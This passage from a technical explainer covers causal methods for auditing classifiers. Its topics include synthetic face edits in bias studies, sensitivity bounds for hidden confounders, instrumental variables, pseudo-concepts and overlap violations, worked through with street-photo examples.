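If the second assumption fails, the estimate describes the effect in tidy, rewritten text, which may differ from the effect in the original. The target concept must also make sense for every text. When Reber and colleagues had neutral questions rewritten to change their sentiment, a question about folding clothes became one about how to make them "frustratingly square".

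The same idea may help with images. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, comparing two generated images was usually more accurate than comparing a real image with a generated one. Two images from the same generator share its blur and other artifacts, so these cancel out in the comparison.

### Synthetic faces

Editing the input can change the result of an audit. An earlier study used portraits of members of six national parliaments and found that commercial gender classifiers made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on other groups. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern when they tested two classifiers they had trained on a copy of that collection. But almost no light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, so comparing skin colours partly means comparing hair lengths.

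They therefore generated faces instead of collecting them. An image generator turns a list of numbers into a face. People labelled 5,000 of these faces, and the researchers used the labels to find which direction to shift the numbers in to change each attribute. From each of 1,000 starting points, they produced eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

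At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers reduced this side effect by adjusting each direction so that moving along it no longer changed their linear models' scores for the other attributes. They then had five people label each attribute of every face and used these labels, not the generator's settings, as the true values. For example, one face that the generator was meant to make female looked male to the annotators. After removing unrealistic and ambiguous faces, and those of children and teenagers, they had 5,335 images.

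On these faces, both classifiers still made more mistakes with women than with men, and more with short-haired women than with long-haired ones. Skin colour had no consistent effect within groups of the same gender and hair length. This suggests that hair length caused at least part of the difference in the parliamentary portraits. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test the commercial systems on the new faces, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour in those systems. The generator had also learned mostly from photos of light-skinned people, so its dark-skinned faces may lack whatever makes some real ones hard to classify.

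Racial differences sometimes remain in experiments of this kind. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used this approach to test three systems that judge whether two photos show the same person, with 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces and 555,000 human annotations. The systems were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces.

### Editing or adjusting?

Editing the input does not require overlap or accurate labels for the confounders, as adjustment does. But the editor must change nothing else that affects the score, and the edited inputs must be natural enough that the classifier does not react to traces of the edit. Adjustment avoids the problem of traces because it uses real photos.

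Adjustment is safer when there are a few well-labelled confounders and plenty of photos of every combination. Editing is more attractive when the confounders are numerous or some combinations are missing, but an editor trained on the same kind of photos is most likely to make mistakes on the missing combinations.

The assumption behind editing is easier to check than ignorability, which involves scores that are never observed. An analyst can look at an edited photo and see whether the bicycle is still there. If 100 of the 400 edits to photos with both vehicles removed the bicycle, the analyst can discard them and estimate an effect of 0.20 from the other 300. This is safe only if the failures are unrelated to the size of the effect. An editor may fail mainly when the car stands in front of the bicycle, and the remaining photos would then provide little evidence about the effect in such cases.

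The analyst can also keep all the edits and adjust for what changed. Balakrishnan and colleagues do this with a regression that predicts a classifier's mistakes from all the attributes annotators labelled in the generated faces. In the street photos, the same approach would subtract the bicycle's share, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, from the measured 0.35. This correction covers only labelled concepts. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that earrings may also have affected their results, but they had not asked the annotators to label them.

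## What if a relevant concept is unlabelled or never appears apart from the target?

The earrings on the synthetic faces are an example of an unlabelled concept. If such a concept is a confounder, ignorability fails, and the estimate stays biased even if the auditor collects many more inputs of the same kind.

If a labelled concept nearly always appears with the target, the problem is instead that overlap fails or almost fails. New inputs with the rare combinations would help.

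### How strong would a hidden concept have to be?

The bias formula also applies within groups of inputs that have the same labels. Among street photos with the same bicycle label, photos with a car score 0.20 higher than photos without one. An unlabelled concept could account for this whole difference if its effect on the score, multiplied by the gap in how often it appears with and without a car, equals 0.20. For example, a concept that raises the score by 0.5 would be enough if it appeared 40 percentage points more often in the photos with a car.

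Suppose the classifier ignores cars and adds 0.6 to its score for a bicycle and 0.4 for a traffic light. Traffic lights appear in 75% of photos with a car and 25% of photos without one, whether or not there is a bicycle. The four groups have the same average scores as before. For example, photos with both vehicles score 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9 on average. An auditor with labels for only cars and bicycles would again estimate that cars have an effect of 0.20, but the true effect is now 0.

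A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer. The 1959 paper showed that a hidden confounder would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain away the link. Few people thought that likely, so the result strengthened the case that smoking is harmful.

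### Estimating an isolated effect

For isolated effects, which hold the rest of the text fixed, Lin and colleagues combine an estimator with a sensitivity analysis. Let S be a summary of everything in the text except the target concept T, and let Y be the response. They train one model, g(T, S), to predict the response and another to predict T from S. The estimate is

**Effect** = average of [g(1, S) − g(0, S)] + average of [w × (Y − g(T, S))],

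where the weight w is 1 / P(T = 1 | S) for texts with T and −1 / P(T = 0 | S) for texts without it. The first average is the predicted effect, and the second corrects it for prediction errors, as in Gui and Veitch's formula.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either model is right. In the street photos, suppose g wrongly predicts 0.5 for every photo. The first average is then 0, but the second is 0.20 if the weights are correct. Double robustness doesn't protect against an omitted concept, because both models use the same summary, S. If S leaves out the bicycle, both models are wrong and the estimate is 0.56.

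Lin and colleagues measure two properties of the summary:

- **Fidelity**, σ², is the average squared prediction error of g.
- **Overlap**, ν², is the average squared weight. It is large when S predicts T almost perfectly, because a few inputs then get huge weights.

Lower values are better for both. They limit the bias as follows:

**|Bias|** ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

The auditor has to guess the last two factors, which describe the hidden concepts. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the response that these concepts would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which ν² would rise if S included them.

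The formula comes from *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021), which also gives an exact version, in which the bias equals the right-hand side times the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the predictions and in the weights. A hidden concept can therefore strongly influence both and still cause no bias, if the two kinds of error are uncorrelated.

When only the bicycle is unlabelled in the original street photos, the limit is 0.24 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.36, which equals the bias of the naive difference. With bicycles held fixed, the limit for the traffic lights is 0.17 × 2.5 × 1 × 0.83 = 0.36, but the actual bias is 0.20.

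### Why more variables can help or hurt

Adding a concept to the summary usually lowers σ because g can predict the response better. But it also tends to raise ν because the summary then predicts T better. Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that the first change reduces the bias a hidden confounder can cause, while the second increases it.

The table shows this for the classifier that responds only to bicycles and traffic lights, so the true effect of a car is 0. The parking signs, from an earlier example, appear in 95% of photos with a car and 5% of those without one, and don't affect the score.

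| Concepts held fixed | Estimated effect | σ | ν | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 0.46 |
| Bicycle and parking sign | 0.20 | 0.17 | 7.9 | 0.15 |
| Bicycle and traffic light | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | Undefined |

Holding the bicycle fixed lowers σ at a small cost in ν. Adding the parking sign triples ν and gains nothing.

The robustness value in the last column is the size of the estimate divided by σ × ν. C_Y × C_D would have to reach this value before hidden concepts could reduce the estimate to zero. To judge whether such strong hidden concepts are plausible, an auditor can leave out a labelled concept and calculate C_Y and C_D for it. For the bicycle, they are 0.81 and 0.75, so the product is 0.61. This exceeds the robustness value of 0.46, so a hidden concept as influential as the bicycle could account for the whole estimate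 of 0.20.

Lin and colleagues also use robustness values to compare summaries, which is riskier. In the table, the naive difference has the highest robustness value and the largest error. Confounding has inflated the estimate, and a larger estimate takes more bias to cancel. The robustness value is therefore more useful for questioning one estimate than for choosing between several.

σ is more informative for a classifier than for human readers, because a classifier's score has no noise of its own. If all photos with the same labels get the same score, as in the original street photos, σ is 0, and the only hidden concept that could still cause bias is one that never appears apart from the car once the labels are held fixed. A large σ is harder to interpret, because it may come from harmless differences such as the size of the bicycle.

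### Tests on product reviews and weight-loss drugs

Lin and colleagues first tested their method on Amazon reviews. They chose the ten word categories that best predicted how many readers would vote a review helpful, such as internet slang and words about the home. They simulated the votes from these categories, so they knew the true effects. They took each category in turn as the target and held between two and nine of the others fixed.

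The estimates generally moved closer to the truth as more categories were held fixed, although for several targets they improved only after the fifth category. As expected, σ² fell and ν² rose. When the votes depended on the categories in a more complicated way, the estimate for internet slang began to move away from the truth after the sixth category. Its robustness value fell sharply at the same point, and ν² jumped when the ninth category was added. An auditor could have seen both warning signs without knowing the true effect.

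The second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The treatment was which drug they took, and the outcome was whether they had lost more than 5% of their starting weight. A clinical trial provided the benchmark. Lin and colleagues summarised the rest of each post in many ways, including counts of word categories, embeddings and answers from GPT-3.5.

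Every adjusted estimate had a 95% confidence interval that included both the trial's result and zero, so the drugs could have been equally good. Most of the estimates favoured tirzepatide, as the trial did. The quantity ν² is an average of squares and cannot be negative, but its estimate was negative for some summaries, which Lin and colleagues attribute to noise. Compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers moved their estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it.

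Lin and colleagues then checked one of the best summaries by leaving out relevant categories, such as exercise. Hidden concepts about as strong as these categories could not have changed the sign of the estimate, and neither could the information lost by masking the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". But this check covers only bias, and the wide confidence intervals show that chance alone could have changed the sign. The test is also only indirect evidence about concept effects, because the text here reports a treatment that happened outside it.

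Adjustment that works for one outcome can fail for another. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares estimates from observational data on a new software feature with experimental results. Careful adjustment reproduced the experimental effect on general device performance but not on a more targeted measure. The paper suggests that a hidden variable confounded only the second outcome. An audit could have the same problem if unlabelled traffic lights affected a classifier's "bicycle" score but not its "bus" score.

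### Using the class label to clean the concept labels

Some researchers have tried to remove the influence of hidden variables instead of limiting it. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts. They worry that a hidden variable affects both the image and its concept labels. In one photo of a pelagic cormorant, for example, the colours and reflections led an annotator to record a green back, which is unlikely for that species.

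Bahadori and Heckerman address hidden confounding with a method based on instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment, is unrelated to the hidden confounder and affects the outcome only through the treatment. They use the class label as an instrument for the concepts. They assume that a concept label is the sum of a part that depends on the class, a part that depends on the hidden confounder, and noise. If the confounder and the noise are unrelated to the class, averaging the concept label over all images of a class leaves only the part that depends on the class, plus a constant. They therefore replace each concept label with its class average and train the model on these averages.

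They tested this on 11,788 photos of 200 bird species with labels for 312 concepts. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of photos, up from 39.5%. In some photos of ivory gulls, annotators could not tell whether the bird's back was green and recorded 0.5. The new model predicted 0.08, close to the species average of 0.06.

These results show that the averages were better training data than the individual labels, but they don't show that confounding was the reason. Averaging also removes ordinary annotation mistakes. It may remove real differences too, since males and females of many species have different plumage.

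The assumption that the confounder is unrelated to the class is plausible for an accidental reflection but doubtful for the background as a whole, because some birds appear mostly over water and others mostly among leaves. If green surroundings make annotators mistakenly see green feathers, the average for a forest species includes that mistake.

Bahadori and Heckerman wanted better concepts for a new model. But the class is usually a poor instrument for measuring a concept's effect on an existing classifier, because it is often the main confounder, as the bicycle is in the street photos. Replacing each car label in those photos with its class average gives 0.8 for every photo with a bicycle and 0.2 for the rest. These two groups have average scores of 0.86 and 0.14, so the estimated effect of a car would be (0.86 − 0.14) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2, while the true effect is 0.20. The estimate is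 wrong because averaging keeps only the variation in cars that goes with bicycles.

### Stand-ins for unlabelled concepts

*MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) presents a method for handling unlabelled concepts. The method takes the list of numbers that a language model computes for each text and subtracts whatever the labelled concepts can predict. The remainder is used to form "pseudo-concepts", which are meant to stand in for the missing concepts. A linear model then predicts the classifier's output from both sets of concepts.

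This assumes that the classifier's output is a weighted sum of all the concepts, and that the language model's numbers contain all the information about the missing ones. The first assumption is at best an approximation, since good food may matter less to a rating when the service is terrible. The second is fairly plausible if the numbers come from the last layer of the classifier under study, because that layer must contain whatever the classifier uses.

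Even if both assumptions hold, the method cannot remove the confounding. The pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts by design, so adding them to an ordinary least-squares regression doesn't change the labelled concepts' coefficients. If only cars have labels in the street photos, the pseudo-concept is the part of the bicycle label that can't be predicted from the car label. The coefficient for cars is 0.56 with or without it, the same as with residualized embeddings.

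Yet Gao and Chen's method did better than a regression on the labelled concepts alone. They used the CEBaB restaurant reviews and hid one or two of the four aspects from each method. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual changes in the classifier's output (lower is better).

| Classifier and number of hidden aspects | Regression | With pseudo-concepts | Model trained on human edits |
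|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| BERT, two | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3, one | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, two | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The improvement probably comes from how both methods calculate an effect. They predict the output for the edited review and subtract the classifier's actual output for the original. Suppose a regression predicts 3.5 stars for a review that the classifier gives 4.5, and that better service adds 0.5 to the prediction. The estimated effect is then 4.0 − 4.5 = −0.5, although the regression's coefficient is +0.5. Pseudo-concepts reduce this kind of error by helping to predict each review's output. That is useful for explaining a single review, but it doesn't show that the coefficients are less biased.

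Gao and Chen tested their method only on CEBaB, which they considered the only suitable public dataset. Toker and colleagues have since built three datasets that would allow a broader test, because the strength of each confounder is known.

### When two concepts almost always occur together

Now suppose that every relevant concept has a label, but cars and bicycles occur together even more often. In a new collection of 1,000 street photos, cars appear in 99% of the 500 photos with a bicycle and in 1% of the 500 without one.

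| | Car | No car |
|---|---|---|
| **Bicycle** | 495 photos | 5 photos |
| **No bicycle** | 5 photos | 495 photos |

Adjustment still gives 0.20 on average, but the estimate now depends heavily on ten photos. If scores vary equally within every group, the estimate's standard error is four times as large as in the original collection. If one of the five photos with only a bicycle scores 0.2 instead of 0.7, perhaps because the bicycle is hard to see, the estimated effect rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

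Small labelling errors also become serious. Suppose 1% of the car labels are wrong, at random. About five of the 495 photos with both vehicles are then labelled "no car", and they make up half of the group labelled as showing only a bicycle. That group's average score rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The same thing happens among photos without a bicycle, and the estimated effect falls by half, to 0.10. In the original collection, the same error rate would lower the estimate only to about 0.19.

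Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, distinguish practical violations of overlap, like this one, from structural violations, in which a combination cannot occur. Collecting more data helps only with practical violations. For example, photos of a car wheel without a car are rare but possible, whereas no photo can show a red car without showing a car.

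### Limiting the claim

The most common remedy is to report the effect only for the kinds of input where both values of T occur often enough. Suppose a tenth of the photos in a collection show motorways. These photos all contain cars and no bicycles, and they score 0.3. For the other photos, adjustment gives an effect of 0.20. The auditor can report that effect and state that it applies only away from motorways. This answers a narrower question, but it needs no assumption about motorways without cars.

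Two other versions of this remedy are trimming, which drops inputs whose propensity score is close to 0 or 1, and overlap weighting, which gives such inputs less weight. Susmann and colleagues point out that the remaining population can be hard to describe when there are many variables. Unlike "photos away from motorways", "photos with a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9" is not a clear description. Trimming to that range would also remove every photo in the 99-to-1 collection, because each has a propensity score of 0.99 or 0.01.

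Susmann and colleagues propose keeping the original question and answering it with a range. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, so must the unknown average score that the motorway photos would get without their cars. The average effect over the whole collection is then at least 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (0.3 − 1) = 0.11 and at most 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.21. The width of the range, 0.10, equals the share of photos without overlap. The range still depends on ignorability, so the true effect could lie outside it if there is a hidden concept.

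The range is much less useful when overlap fails everywhere. If cars and bicycles never appeared apart, half of the photos would show both and score 0.9, and half would show neither and score 0.1. The effect of a car could then be anything from −0.10 to 0.90.

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how fast the expected outcome can change outside the region with enough data. It estimates the outcome only within that region. This works for concepts that vary by degree. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, no photo with a car is darker than 0.3, and those at 0.3 score 0.5 on average. If the average can change by at most 1.5 per unit of brightness, it must lie between 0.2 and 0.8 at a brightness of 0.1. Someone still has to choose the limit, and data from the brighter photos can show only that it is too low.

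### Finding the missing combinations

Collecting the rare combinations takes more work, but it can answer the original question. At the same rates as before, an auditor would need 20,000 photos to have 100 in each rare group. An auditor who searched specifically for bicycles without cars and cars without bicycles would need only 190 more photos, which would bring the standard error back to about its original level.

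The new photos change how common each combination is, so the auditor should still weight the groups by how common bicycles were in the original collection. The search can also introduce a confounder. If all the new photos of bicycles without cars come from car-free cycling streets, those streets may differ from ordinary ones in other ways that change the score.

Editing cars or bicycles out of existing photos would also fill the rare groups, but this collection has only five examples of each to train an editing model on.

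### What extrapolation must assume

The last option is to fit a model to the combinations that exist and use it to predict the others. Suppose a collection has no photos of a car without a bicycle. Photos with both score 0.9, photos with only a bicycle score 0.7, and photos with neither score 0.1. A model that adds the two effects predicts 0.1 + (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.3 for the missing group, which is correct.

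The same model fails if cars hide parts of bicycles. In an earlier example, a bicycle added 0.6 without a car and 0.3 with one, so photos with both scored 0.6. The model would then predict 0.1 + (0.6 − 0.7) = 0 for a car alone, instead of the correct 0.3. It would fit the three observed groups perfectly whether or not cars hide parts of bicycles. If cars and bicycles never appear apart, even assuming that effects add up isn't enough, because the data show only that the two effects sum to 0.8.

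Cai and colleagues work out exactly what such a model must assume when ignorability holds but overlap fails. The data determine the average effect only if, whenever two outcome models the analyst allows agree throughout a region with enough observations, they also give the same average over the whole population. In other words, an allowed model's values inside the region must determine its average outside it.

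Polynomials meet this condition. If the average score is a polynomial function of brightness, its values over any range of brightness determine it everywhere. Cai and colleagues use this to extend the analysis of regression discontinuity designs, in which a cutoff decides who gets a treatment. Earlier results for the average effect in these designs assumed straight lines, but theirs allow any polynomial.

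This result is of limited help in an audit because it requires variables that can take a continuous range of values, while a bicycle label has only two. It also describes only what unlimited data could reveal. Two polynomials can be almost identical for brightness above 0.3 and very different below it, so limited data may not distinguish them. Cai and colleagues prove a guarantee for their estimator in which halving the error takes roughly 16 times as many observations, and more if the set of allowed models also has to grow.

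Cai and colleagues also note that the available data cannot confirm such assumptions, so an analyst can't use it to choose between estimators. Medical researchers often can't go further, because they can't give patients a treatment just to check a model. An auditor who can run the classifier can test it on new images. If the model predicts an average score of 0.3 for a car without a bicycle, the auditor can photograph a few cars on streets without bicycles and compare the classifier's scores with that prediction.
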